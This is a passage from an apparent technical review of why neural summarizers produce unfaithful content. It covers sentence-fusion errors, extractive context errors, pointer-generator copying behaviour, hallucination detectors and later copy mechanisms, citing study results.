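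Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2020) studied these connections in *Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization*. One article in their study reports that the singer Johnny Kemp died in Jamaica, and a second sentence adds that "the singer" is believed to have drowned at a beach. The human-written summary correctly replaces "the singer" with Kemp's name.

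The pointer-generator made the same kind of substitution in a story about the actor Robert Downey Jr., who had walked out of an interview with a British journalist. According to the article, the journalist "started asking personal questions about the actor's political beliefs". The pointer-generator replaced the journalist with the actor, writing that "Robert Downey Jr started asking personal questions about the actor's political beliefs". Every word comes from the two source sentences, and the only two adjacent words that don't appear together there are "Jr started".

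A Transformer without a copy module made a similar mistake. In its source, the actress Kim Richards refused to leave, and the police accuse her of kicking an officer. The model wrote that she "is accused of kicking a police officer who refused to leave". The only word not in the source, "who", attributes the refusal to the officer instead of Richards.

Shared words are a poor guide to these connections. Annotators marked the linked phrases in 1,599 pairs of sentences from CNN/DailyMail, each with a human-written sentence that fused the two. Only 38% of the links involved a shared word, even when different forms of a word counted as the same. Most of the others connected a name, a pronoun or a description with another expression for the same thing. About 6.5% of the pairs had no marked link, often because one event just followed the other.

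Software designed to find expressions that refer to the same thing also did badly. The best of three programs scored 35% on F1, which combines the share of links a program finds with the share of its proposed links that are correct. For links between events, such as "died" and "drowned", none of the three found more than about 3%.

### How often fused sentences are wrong

The 2019 study by Lebanoff and colleagues measured how faithful fused sentences were in the output of five summarizers trained on CNN/DailyMail. The team matched each summary sentence to the article sentence with the most similar wording, removed the shared words, and looked for a second article sentence that shared at least two content words with what was left. If they found one, they counted the summary sentence as a fusion.

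By this rule, fusions made up 6.4% of the pointer-generator's sentences and 32% of those in the reference summaries. Durmus and colleagues, who define fusion differently, put the pointer-generator's share at about 12.5%. The model therefore seldom used fusion, the operation most likely to cause this kind of error.

The team drew 100 articles and selected 600 fused sentences, 100 of them from the reference summaries. About four crowd workers judged each fused sentence. They read the article with the two matched sentences highlighted, then decided whether the fused sentence was faithful to the article, whether it was grammatical, and how it combined the two.

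The pointer-generator had the highest faithfulness score of the five systems, 76.9%, compared with 88.4% for the references. The lowest score was 47.0%, from a system with several cooperating encoders. The sample was proportional to how often each system fused sentences, so it included 130 sentences from that system but only 37 from the pointer-generator. With so few, the pointer-generator's true score could easily be ten points higher or lower.

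On average, 38.3% of fused sentences introduced incorrect facts when the five systems are weighted equally, and about 43% did when they are weighted by number of sentences. Two earlier studies that Lebanoff and colleagues cite found errors in 25% and 27% of neural summaries. This suggests that fusion is riskier than summarization in general, but the comparison is indirect because the studies used different annotators and systems. The 2019 study did not include compressed sentences for a direct comparison.

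Faithfulness also depended heavily on how the sentences were merged:

| Method | What it does | Faithful (%) | Content found in the two highlighted sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced concatenation | Joins an unbroken part of each sentence, of similar length | 82.6 | 94.4 |
| Imbalanced concatenation | Joins a longer part of one sentence to a shorter part of the other | 69.4 | 84.6 |
| Entity replacement | Replaces a pronoun or description with another from the second sentence | 53.1 | 77.6 |
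| Other | Any other way of merging | 25.2 | 27.0 |

Concatenation keeps most words next to their original neighbours, so it usually preserves the relations within each part. Entity replacement depends on identifying the right person or thing, which the pointer-generator failed to do with Downey. The pointer-generator used concatenation more than any other system, and the team suggests this may explain its higher score.

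The 25.2% for other methods is harder to interpret because, in most of those cases, the two highlighted sentences did not cover the content of the summary sentence. Some of these summary sentences may have contained invented material, but in others the matching program may have picked the wrong source sentences and misled the annotators. Agreement between annotators was also fairly low. Even so, the drop from balanced concatenation to entity replacement is almost 30 points, and the highlighted sentences covered most of the content in both groups.

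### Nearly all the words, but not the meaning

In a follow-up, *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization*, Lebanoff, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2020) studied fusion separately from the rest of summarization. They trained each model to combine two related sentences into one, using 107,000 examples from CNN/DailyMail.

For the human evaluation, the team chose 200 examples in which every model had combined the two source sentences rather than just shortening one. Five people judged whether each output was true to those sentences and added no new meaning. The team also counted how many of the outputs' words and three-word sequences appeared in the source.

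| Fused sentences from | Judged true (%) | Words from the source (%) | Three-word sequences from the source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 63.6 | 97.5 | 72.8 |
| Pretrained Transformer | 71.7 | 91.9 | 54.2 |
| Transformer with linked phrases | 70.9 | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Human writers | 67.2 | 72.0 | 20.9 |

The pointer-generator took 97.5% of its words from the source, more than any other model, but the judges rated only 63.6% of its sentences as true. The pretrained Transformer reused fewer words, yet its share of sentences rated true was eight points higher. Among these models, reusing more of the source's words did not make the fused sentences more truthful.

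Even the human-written sentences scored only 67.2%, less than four points above the pointer-generator's, so these scores do not mean that more than a third of the pointer-generator's fusions were false. Some of the human-written sentences contained details that were not in the two source sentences, and the team suspects that judges also tend to distrust heavy rewording. The human score is therefore a better benchmark for this test than 100%.

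The third model in the table was given information about which phrases referred to the same thing. One part of its attention could connect only words within such a group, so that "Allan Donald" and "the 48-year-old former Test paceman" would get similar internal representations. This did not raise the truthfulness score, although the model did better on one example the team prints, about the International Criminal Court. The court had opened an examination that could lead to war crimes investigations against Israelis, and Israel and the United States had opposed the Palestinians' efforts to join it. The ordinary Transformer wrote that Israel and the United States were "investigating possible war crimes". The model with linked phrases wrote that they opposed the court's investigation, which is closer to the source but still not quite right, since they had opposed Palestinian membership.

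### The same errors in newer summaries

Language models still connect the wrong pieces of information. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to summarize 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. Annotators looked for several kinds of error, including "wrong linking", in which the summary connects the wrong items from the conversation. In the paper's example, a dish with "roasted beets and potato salad" becomes one with roasted potato and beet salad.

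About 70% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination by the study's strict definition, which includes presenting the turns of a conversation in the wrong order. Most types of hallucination each appeared in about 15% to 30% of them. The errors were not planted, and the prompt included an instruction to summarize faithfully. But Llama-3.3-70B is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these rates may not apply to them.

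Wrong links were also hard for other language models to detect. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 69% on them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 54%, little better than guessing. Both did better, at about 73%, on explanations that the summarizer had added from outside the conversation. Unlike those explanations, a wrong link joins two things that do appear in the conversation.

Some test designers now provoke or create such errors on purpose. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes passages that combine information about two unrelated people in the same profession, so that a summarizer may confuse them. *InFi-Check* (2026) creates false claims for testing fact-checkers by merging two related sentences and assigning the actions or attributes in both to one subject, which is the same kind of error as in the Downey sentence.

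### Copying whole sentences

A system that copies only whole sentences avoids fusion, but its summaries can still mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) examined 1,600 summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles by 16 extractive systems. Most systems copied full sentences, and at least one copied smaller units, roughly clauses. All the summaries kept the copied text in its original order. Two annotators checked each summary independently and then discussed their disagreements.

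They found at least one of five problems in 484 summaries, or 30.3%. Some summaries had more than one.

| Problem | Share of summaries (%) | Does the source entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| A pronoun or description refers to the wrong thing | 3.9 | No |
| A linking word or clause makes a false connection | 1.1 | No |
| A pronoun or description has no clear referent | 15.4 | Usually |
| A linking word or clause lacks the context it needs | 10.7 | Usually |
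| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9 | Usually |

A copied sentence can change meaning when the text before it is left out. An article about Mount Everest begins by saying that most climbers fail to reach the summit, then adds that they leave behind thousands of pounds of trash. The next paragraph starts with "That's why" and describes an Indian army team's plan to collect the trash. One system copied the opening sentence and the one about the army team but left out the text about trash in between. In its summary, "That's why" refers to the climbers' failure to reach the summit.

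A system that copied clauses made a worse error with the same article. It put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", but the climbers had died trying to reach the summit. Both fragments are accurate copies, but together they give a false cause of death.

At most 81 summaries, or about 5%, had either of the two types of error in which the summary states something the source does not entail. The other problems mostly leave readers confused or with a skewed impression. If an article says that Jack eats an orange and John eats an apple, the extracted sentence "He eats an apple" is true of John, but a reader may think it refers to Jack. Whether this counts as unfaithful depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues count it as "broad unfaithfulness" but acknowledge that it is less severe than a statement the source does not entail.

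The 30.3% also includes two systems that nobody could use in practice, because they choose passages by comparing them with the reference summary. These two had the most problems, partly because they often took sentences from the middle of an article without the context that explained them. Copying the first three sentences caused the fewest problems, since the opening of a news story usually makes sense on its own.

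Automatic checks often missed the errors. One entailment classifier's scores correlated only weakly (0.11) with the annotators' overall judgement. The classifier checks each summary sentence separately, and an extracted sentence matches the source perfectly when read alone. A new measure that checks for broken references and missing context reached a correlation of 0.54.

Extraction does prevent the most common errors in abstractive summaries. Zhang and colleagues point out that an extracted sentence cannot contain a wrong entity or a wrong predicate (what the sentence says about its subject), because it is copied unchanged. They cite an earlier finding that the source does not entail about 30% of abstractive summaries from CNN/DailyMail. The comparable figure for extraction is the roughly 5% of summaries that fail the entailment test, not their own 30.3%.

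Copying longer passages therefore removes many errors, and the remaining ones occur where passages are joined or context is missing. If BottomUp had copied the second sentence about the world's oldest person in full, its summary would have kept March 5, 1898 as her date of birth. But that sentence calls her only "the greatgrandmother", so without the first sentence a reader would not know who she was.

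## Why does a summarizer that can copy still invent content?

A copy mechanism allows a summarizer to copy from the source but does not require it to. In the pointer-generator, the generation probability p_gen sets the balance between copying and generating at every step, and the network learns its values from the reference summaries. If the references contain details that are missing from the articles, copying cannot reproduce them, so the network learns to generate them.

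### How one unsupported word changes the loss

In the Zac Goldsmith example, the year of the mayoral election, 2016, appears in the BBC's reference summary but not in the article, so no attention can fall on it and the copy term in the formula from See and colleagues is zero. This leaves:

P(2016) = p_gen × P_vocab(2016)

loss = −log(p_gen × P_vocab(2016))

Suppose P_vocab is 0.05. With p_gen at 0.2, the word has a probability of 0.01 and the loss is 4.61. Raising p_gen to 0.8 cuts the loss to 3.22. If the network also raises P_vocab to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.92. But since the article doesn't state the year, the network can only raise P_vocab by learning to guess the year from those that usually appear in BBC sentences about such elections.

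In the same formula, let A(w) be the total attention on a word w in the source. Raising p_gen makes w more probable whenever P_vocab(w) is greater than A(w). A(w) is zero for a word missing from the source, so every such word in a reference summary pushes p_gen up. A rare name in the article usually has the opposite effect, because its A(w) is greater than its P_vocab(w).

The network has to set p_gen, the weight on generating rather than copying, without access to the next reference word. If, in some type of context, 70% of the reference words are missing from the article and the other 30% can only come from copying, the average loss is lowest when p_gen is 0.7. After training, the network will put 70% of the weight on generating in such contexts, even when the right word is in the article. Real contexts are less clear-cut because many words can be either generated or copied.

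Good paraphrases also train the network to generate words that aren't in the source. An article about a victory may not contain the word "beat", just as the article about Goldsmith doesn't contain "2016", and the loss treats both words alike. About three quarters of XSum's references contain unsupported content, so training often rewards the network for guessing.

Maynez and colleagues argue that a decoder with too little information from the source works like an open-ended language model, which just continues a text plausibly. Their GPT-2 summarizer gave the correct year, 2016, for the election Zac Goldsmith ran in, but in the same sentence it called him "Zac Goldwin" and wrongly described him as seeking the Labour nomination.

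### Invention comes late in training

In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) tracked when networks learn such details. They fine-tuned two pretrained Transformers, BART and PEGASUS, by training them further on summaries. For each dataset, they generated summaries of the same 800 articles at ten stages of this training.

On XSum, BART's factual errors gradually became more common during training, although the team had expected them to become rarer. After only 10% of the training, its summaries were already about as heavily reworded as the references, but the error rate kept rising, so more rewording cannot explain the later errors. ROUGE-1 also rose after that point, from 41.9 to 44.7, and anyone who judged the model by ROUGE alone would have seen only improvement. The trend in errors is more reliable than the exact rates because an automatic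 classifier counted them.

One article describes a suspect package at the offices of Naomi Long, a Belfast MP. Its reference summary contains the word "package", which the article supports, and "party", which it does not. During training, BART soon gave "package" a high probability, while "party" became likely only later and never reached the same level. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) calls learning unsupported content from references "imitative falsehood", and adds that fine-tuning can make a model lose factual behavior it acquired in pretraining.

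### How much the pointer-generator copies

Training has a large effect on p_gen. In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) compared the pointer-generator that See's team had released, trained on CNN/DailyMail, with one they trained on XSum using the same code. Mean p_gen on the test summaries was 0.20 for the CNN/DailyMail model and 0.83 for the XSum model. They left coverage, which reduces repetition, out of the XSum model because it made that model's hallucinations more severe.

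The XSum model mainly copied parts of quotations and proper names, such as "Smiler", the name of a rollercoaster. Most verbs came from the generator, so the model could copy a name correctly and still make a false claim about it.

Both models relied more on generating when the generator was confident, meaning that it gave most of the probability to a few words. The correlation between p_gen and the generator's uncertainty was −0.47 on CNN/DailyMail and −0.55 on XSum. But a generator can be confident just because a phrase is common. In its summary of the rollercoaster story, the XSum model wrote that firefighters "are continuing to search for a man", although the article describes the rescue in the past tense. Wilber and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a stock phrase from news reports.

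The CNN/DailyMail model made little use of its ability to generate words. Full stops made up 5% of its output tokens but 22% of the total p_gen. Even at the ends of sentences it often reproduced the article, since 52% of the five-token sequences that ended a sentence also appeared in the article.

To find out what the generator could do without so much copying, the team changed p_gen while the CNN/DailyMail model was writing:

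new p_gen = p_min + (1 − p_min) × p_gen

Setting p_min to 0 changes nothing, while setting it to 1 means the model can only generate. At 0.75, an original p_gen of 0.20 becomes 0.80, close to the XSum model's average. One of the test articles reports that the footballer Raheem Sterling, 20, is not ready to sign a new contract with Liverpool and has scored six goals this season.

| p_min | What the summary states |
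|---|---|
| 0 | Sterling is not ready to sign a new contract and has six goals, one fewer than Jon Walters |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | Sterling is not ready to sign, and has six goals (stated twice) |
| 0.75 | Sterling is not ready to sign a new deal; he has six Premier League goals, then three goals |
| 1 | Manchester United face Manchester City on Saturday; a striker has four goals; a 19-year-old has three |

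At 0.75, the model harmlessly replaced "contract" with "deal", but contradicted itself about the goals. At 1, it got the player's age wrong, described a match that the article never mentions, and added an invitation to click for the latest Premier League news. The reference summary for this article ends with a similar line about Liverpool news, so the model had probably learned to add such lines from its training data.

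Even when the generation probability is set to 1, information from the article still reaches the generator through the context vector, but this was not enough to keep the details right. However, the model was not trained under this condition, and the paper prints only a few examples, which illustrate the kinds of error to expect but not how common they are.

### The gap between training and use

See and colleagues noticed that their model behaved differently in training and in use. During training on CNN/DailyMail, the mean p_gen rose from about 0.30 to 0.53. When the finished model wrote summaries, it was only 0.17. (Wilber and colleagues' figure of 0.20 is for the released model.)

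The likely reason is a mismatch between training and use, which researchers call exposure bias. In training, the model predicts each word from the preceding words of a human-written reference summary, but in use it has only its own earlier words, including any mistakes.

On CNN/DailyMail, the mismatch between training and testing seems to increase copying. The reference summaries used in training often depart from the article's wording, which forces the model to generate words. But when the model continues from its own output at test time and has just copied a few words, the next word in the article is an easy continuation. A model that mostly generates could instead drift further from the source, because each new word depends on the words it has already written.

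Machine translation provides evidence of that danger. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English systems on medical texts and tested them on other material, such as film subtitles and the Koran. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the original. On medical texts, 1–2% of translations were hallucinations, compared with 33–35% on the unfamiliar material. One system translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", and a line from the Koran as "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like a warning from a medicine leaflet.

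The researchers then measured the probability the system gave each word of a correct translation, and compared this with the probabilities it gave words in random sentences from the medical data. The correct translation was clearly more probable only at the first few positions. After that, the random sentences were about as probable, so the probabilities did little to steer a system that started wrongly back to the source.

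Wang and Sennrich also tried minimum risk training, which avoids exposure bias. The system produces several translations of its own, and training makes the ones that score best against the reference more likely. Hallucinations on unfamiliar material fell from 35% to 29% in one setting and from 33% to 26% in another. Most hallucinations remained, so exposure bias is at most a partial explanation. Minimum risk training also changes the training objective, which may account for some of the improvement. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) points out that Wang and Sennrich did not directly measure whether their systems relied too heavily on earlier output.

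A similar chain of words could explain the pointer-generator's "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The article mentions UKIP supporters. Nigel Farage led the party for most of the years XSum covers, so "UKIP leader" would often have preceded "Nigel" in the training data. After writing "Nigel", the model could have copied "Goldsmith" from the article. This explanation is a reconstruction, but later research found the same kind of behavior in a model without a copy switch.

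### Words that do not need the article

BART has no p_gen to inspect, so Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, tested its dependence on the source by removing the article. For each word of a summary, they compared the prediction the summarizer made with the article to two predictions made from only the preceding words of the summary, one by the same summarizer and one by BART before it was trained to summarize.

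On XSum, both predictions made without the article were close to the full model's for 17.6% of the words, so learned language patterns were enough to produce them. For 69.6%, neither prediction was close, so the model needed the article. The remaining words fell in between or matched only one of the two predictions.

Nearly half of the habitual words were prepositions or words such as "the", which are harmless. But 13.5% were nouns, and some completed a name. In a summary about the London mayoral election, the summarizer gave "Khan" a probability of 99% after "Sadiq" without seeing the article. That was correct here, but such a strong expectation could lead it to write "Khan" when the article is about another Sadiq.

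The summarizer had also memorized whole phrases. About 0.5% of XSum's training summaries begin with the same words about a series of letters from African journalists. Across XSum's training summaries, "from" follows "letters" 49% of the time, compared with less than 3% in CNN/DailyMail.

These results show only that the full model could have predicted the habitual words without the article, not that it ignored the article when it wrote them. A word can also depend on the article without being supported by it. When the team showed the model just the word "minister" from the article, the probability of "Cameron" after "David" rose from 1% to 90%, because that word cued a name the model had memorized.

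In another case, the source led the model to a false statement. The rider Charlotte Dujardin had said that the Rio Olympics would be the last for her horse, Valegro. In the summary, Dujardin was the one retiring. Two sentences of the article together were enough to produce this error, though no single sentence was.

### Attention can be normal when the summary is wrong

If a summarizer invented content because it lost track of the source, its attention weights should show this. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk tested this idea in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (June 2026). Their main score measures how far the attention is from an even spread over the source. It is the least work needed to even out the weights, counting both how much weight is moved and how far. Another score measures how often the strongest attention returns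 to the same source word.

They first applied the scores to 3,414 German–English translations that people had already labelled. In translations completely detached from the source, the attention tended to stick to one position from the start. The best-performing score separated these from correct translations with an AUROC of 0.957. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance. For translations still partly connected to the source, the same score reached only 0.672.

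The team then tested 1,116 summaries, half from CNN/DailyMail and half from XSum. The attention score achieved an average balanced accuracy of 57.4%, while MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents, achieved 72.1%. The attention score did worse even though the team gave it an advantage by choosing its threshold on the test summaries.

Onyshchuk and colleagues conclude that summarizers often attend to the right material and then misuse it. That would fit both the Dujardin error and the pointer-generator's error about Robert Downey Jr. But the evidence is indirect, because the score measures how concentrated the attention is, not whether it falls on the right words. The attention also came from T5, a Transformer that apparently did not write the summaries being judged. The score may therefore have detected errors poorly because it was the wrong signal to measure.

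Other internal signals are more informative. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave a separate language model a source followed by a sentence about it. They trained a linear classifier on the model's internal vector at the final full stop to identify unsupported sentences. The classifier's F1 score was 0.97 on XSum and 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail.

An attention-based detector did only 5 to 8 points worse than the linear classifier on the news articles. The difference was much larger on short stories with logical contradictions, such as a bald character going for a haircut, where the detector scored 0.48 and the classifier 0.75. Strengthening or weakening the pattern that the classifier had found also changed how often a model hallucinated. Language models can thus represent a mismatch with the source internally, but ordinary training does not ensure that they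 avoid one when they write.

The near-perfect scores on news are probably too optimistic for real summaries. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote both the faithful and the unfaithful sentences on request, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) adds to this doubt by finding that internal states mainly reveal whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the result is correct. False statements based on strong associations can arise in almost the same way as true ones. That study, though, covers recall from memory, where there is no source to compare with.

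### Source and memory in current models

Newer language models may contain something like p_gen without anyone having built it in. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) describes earlier work by Minder and colleagues, who found a one-dimensional "knob" inside language models. Turning it makes a model follow either the supplied text or its stored knowledge. Whether a model uses this knob when nobody interferes was still an open question. A further complication, cited in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), is that some attention heads, the units that carry out attention, can switch from favouring the text to favouring memory when the strength of the conflict between them changes slightly.

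Current models usually follow a document that contradicts what they have learned. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, and put a false statement before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had already given their own answer, the figure fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. In that case, well-known facts were harder to override than obscure ones.

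The instructions mattered even more. When told to use their own knowledge, the models followed the false statement in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Summarization is closest to the condition in which they followed it almost every time, where the model has one document and has given no earlier answer. But the tests used a one-sentence statement and a short answer, which are much simpler than an article and a summary.

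Augenstein (2026), however, writes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore a text that conflicts with what they learned in training. Jeripity Venkata attributes much of the disagreement among researchers to how they create the conflict. In one earlier study, which replaced a name in an otherwise unchanged passage, models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time. In another, which used fluent passages written to support a false answer, they followed the text about 96% of the time. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models almost always adopt the answer in a coherent false paragraph.

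According to *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025), models also rely more on memory in such conflicts as the supplied text gets longer. This could be one reason hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard tend to rise with article length.

A model can follow the source whenever it conflicts with the model's own knowledge and still add things the source doesn't contain. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) examined nine models when the text and their knowledge agreed. Up to 30% of the knowledge in their responses came from memory. Such additions are closer to the "2016" problem than direct contradictions are, because nothing in the source rules them out. The models are now old, so the share may have changed. *MemoReason* (2026) looked at questions that a document does not contain enough evidence to answer. Models seemed slightly more likely to answer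 anyway when the document was about real people or things instead of fictitious ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Training data also affects how these models use the source. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found few examples whose answers depended on text from the user in three datasets for teaching models to follow instructions. The study's explanation is that models trained on such data learn to give the user's text less weight. A different training goal can have the opposite effect. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), training on people's choices between summaries consistently made models copy more, and the model that copied most was accurate largely because it copied.

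## Have better copy mechanisms closed the gap?

The pointer-generator copies one word at a time, using its attention weights to choose the word, and it learns when to copy only from the reference summaries. Later researchers changed which words it can copy, how often it copies and how much it copies in one step. Others added copying to large language models. Most of these changes brought the output closer to the source's wording, but they improved faithfulness only in some cases, and usually only slightly.

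### Limiting which words the model can copy

*Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (Gehrmann, Deng and Rush, 2018) introduced BottomUp, a system designed to make the pointer-generator copy more selectively. More than half of the words the pointer-generator copied were in runs of over ten words, compared with 10% in the reference summaries. BottomUp still wrote, falsely, that the world's oldest person had died on March 5, 1898.

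BottomUp adds a second network, the content selector, which reads the article and gives each word a probability q_i of appearing in the summary. While the pointer-generator writes, the system masks its attention weights for copying:

copy weight of word i = a_i if q_i > ε, and 0 otherwise

The threshold ε is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the system rescales the remaining weights. The encoder still reads the whole article, and the generator can still produce a masked word from its vocabulary.

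The mask can shorten a sentence well. The pointer-generator copied a full sentence from an article about Angela Merkel's holiday, including her husband's name and profession. BottomUp left out both details and kept the rest. With the mask, ROUGE-1 rose from 39.1 to 41.2, above the 40.1 for using an article's first three sentences as the summary. The share of summary words that do not occur in the article fell from 2.2% to 0.5%.

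But BottomUp's fused sentences were less faithful. In the 2019 study by Lebanoff and colleagues, annotators judged 56.9% of them faithful, compared with 76.9% for the plain pointer-generator. The size of the gap is uncertain because the pointer-generator's sample was so small, but Durmus and colleagues also found BottomUp less faithful, by six points. BottomUp also fuses sentences more often (16% of its output, compared with 6% for the pointer-generator).

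Lebanoff and colleagues suspect that BottomUp joins pieces of text that do not belong together. The design makes this likely because the selector scores words separately, so it can select both "died" and "March 5, 1898" even if they do not go together. The mask also interrupts long copied runs, and at each interruption the model has to generate the missing word or continue with a different one, which may come from another sentence.

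### Keeping attention on the same subject

For *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019) had three annotators check the plain pointer-generator's summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. At least two of the three found factual errors in eight summaries. Many errors began when the model's attention shifted partway through one sentence to another containing the same word or punctuation mark.

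One article reports that Rand Paul announced his presidential campaign "in louisville, kentucky," and that "in ferguson, missouri," the shadow of Michael Brown's shooting hung over the city. The model copied the first passage through "kentucky," and then continued with the text that follows "missouri," in the second. Its summary therefore placed the shooting and the protests in Kentucky.

This happens partly because only the encoder's vector h_i differs between source positions in the attention formula. If the encoder gives two commas nearly the same vector, they receive nearly the same attention, whatever the model has just written.

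Chawla and colleagues added a term to each source word's attention score:

W_a × Σ_j a_j(previous step) × m(j, i)

Here m(j, i) counts the people or things that the clauses around words j and i both mention, and W_a is learned. The term steers attention towards text about the same subject. Annotators rated the new summaries more factual for 31 of the 100 articles, including seven of the eight that had contained errors. The paper doesn't report how many summaries became worse. The method also needs a program that recognizes when two expressions refer to the same thing, and such programs did badly in the later study of linked phrases.

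### Training the model to copy more often

In the pointer-generator, the network is free to choose p_gen, the weight on generating. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism*, removed that freedom during training. Their force-copy model has separate losses for the vocabulary distribution, for the attention and for p_gen. The last of these is:

loss = −log(1 − p_gen) if the reference word occurs in the source

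loss = −log(p_gen) if it does not

About 83% of the words in CNN/DailyMail reference summaries also occur in the article, so this loss trains the model to copy at most steps, even for common words such as "the". The average weight on copying rose from 0.77 to 0.85, but ROUGE hardly changed.

Three people compared summaries of 50 articles. They preferred force-copy for factuality in 16.0% of comparisons and the plain pointer-generator in 4.7%, and called the rest ties. A second version, which learned to copy only words outside the vocabulary, had the highest ROUGE scores of the three models, but the raters preferred it for factuality in only 11.3% of comparisons, against 20.7% for the plain pointer-generator. As with BottomUp, the system with the higher ROUGE score was less faithful.

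Both versions did well at writing basketball reports from tables of statistics. The share of stated facts that matched the table rose from 87.1% to 93.3% with force-copy and to 95.4% with the second version. The model can copy only names and values from the table, so it must generate the rest of the wording. When summarizing a news article, it can copy almost any word, so more copying mostly produces longer extracts.

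Those extracts can leave out the main point. In one example, the article reports that Arsenal beat Burnley 1–0. The plain pointer-generator's summary opened with the result, but Force-copy's opened with a sentence from the article saying that "no other scoreline" could have shown how serious the team was, and never gave the score.

Force-copy also doesn't stop the model from learning from reference summaries that contain unsupported details. For a word like "2016" in the Zac Goldsmith example, the force-copy loss pushes p_gen towards 1, so the model still learns to guess. The summarization tests covered only CNN/DailyMail, and this weakness would matter more on XSum, where such words are much more common.

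### Copying a name in one step

*Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (Xiao and Carenini, 2022) introduces SpanCopy, a method that copies whole entities, such as people, places or dates. SpanCopy can be added to a pretrained summarizer, and Xiao and Carenini added it to PEGASUS.

A separate program first finds the entities in the article. SpanCopy represents each one by the average of the encoder's vectors for its tokens. At every step it scores all the entities against the decoder's state, while the generator scores the vocabulary as usual. A gate, p_copy, weights the two sets of scores before the model turns them into one probability distribution:

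P = softmax[(1 − p_copy) × vocabulary scores, p_copy × entity scores]

If the model selects "Zac Goldsmith" from the entity list, it writes both words at once, so it cannot swap in a different first name. But it can still use the generator, which could produce "Nigel Goldsmith" piece by piece.

Xiao and Carenini measured the share of each summary's entities that occur in the source. To check for lost content, they also measured how many of the reference's entities the summary includes.

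| Dataset | Reference entities found in source (%) | PEGASUS entities found in source (%) | SpanCopy entities found in source (%) | Reference entities included by PEGASUS (%) | Reference entities included by SpanCopy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 80.4 | 89.9 | 91.9 | 46.9 | 43.2 |
| XSum | 39.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 41.1 | 39.9 |
| Medical papers | 70.9 | 67.0 | 68.9 | 22.1 | 23.5 |
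| Scientific preprints | 39.1 | 52.7 | 56.9 | 21.0 | 20.7 |

With SpanCopy, the share of entities found in the source rose by about two points on average, and ROUGE stayed almost the same. The clearest drawback was on CNN/DailyMail, where SpanCopy left out more of the names in the reference.

PEGASUS's summary of a CNN article about Americans stranded in Yemen named Ivan Watson, a CNN correspondent whom the article does not mention, and described him joining a family waiting for evacuation. Xiao and Carenini suspect that the model had learned to associate him with Yemen from other stories in the training data. SpanCopy's summary named only places and people that appear in the article.

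On XSum, SpanCopy's gain over PEGASUS was just 0.7 points. Fewer than 40% of the entities in XSum's reference summaries occur in the articles, and both models scored close to that figure. When trained and tested on a filtered version of XSum, containing only examples in which every reference entity occurs in the article, PEGASUS scored 77.3% and SpanCopy 84.3%. The test articles differ, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but PEGASUS's 36-point rise suggests that the references matter far more than the copying component.

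No human evaluators judged these summaries. The measure checks only whether a name occurs in the source, so the sentence in which Robert Downey Jr. asks himself personal questions would get a perfect score.

### Turning a language model into a pointer-generator

Current language models compute attention weights over the text in their prompt. *LargePiG* (Sun, Si and colleagues, 2024) uses these weights to build a pointer-generator without any training. It mixes copying and generating in the same way as the original pointer-generator, with the language model's ordinary next-word prediction as the generator. For copying, it averages the weights across the model's attention heads, keeps only those on the source, and rescales them to sum to one.

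LargePiG sets the copy probability by comparing the model's layers. Researchers can read a provisional next-word prediction from each layer of a language model. This prediction usually settles before the last layer for words like "of", but tends to keep changing for names, places and dates. LargePiG measures how far the final prediction differs from those of the layers just below it and uses that difference as the copy probability, so it copies more when the model is about to write a factual word.

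Sun and colleagues tested this mainly on writing search queries for videos and documents. They counted how often a model gave the best query a higher probability than every faulty one. With two 7-billion-parameter models and a plain prompt, that rate rose by 1.1 to 3.5 percentage points. In a separate test of completing passages, one older model's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 71.0% on news, but by less than two points on Wikipedia, where stored knowledge is more useful.

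None of these tests involved summaries, and LargePiG still depends on the attention resting on the right word.

### Promoting word pairs from the source

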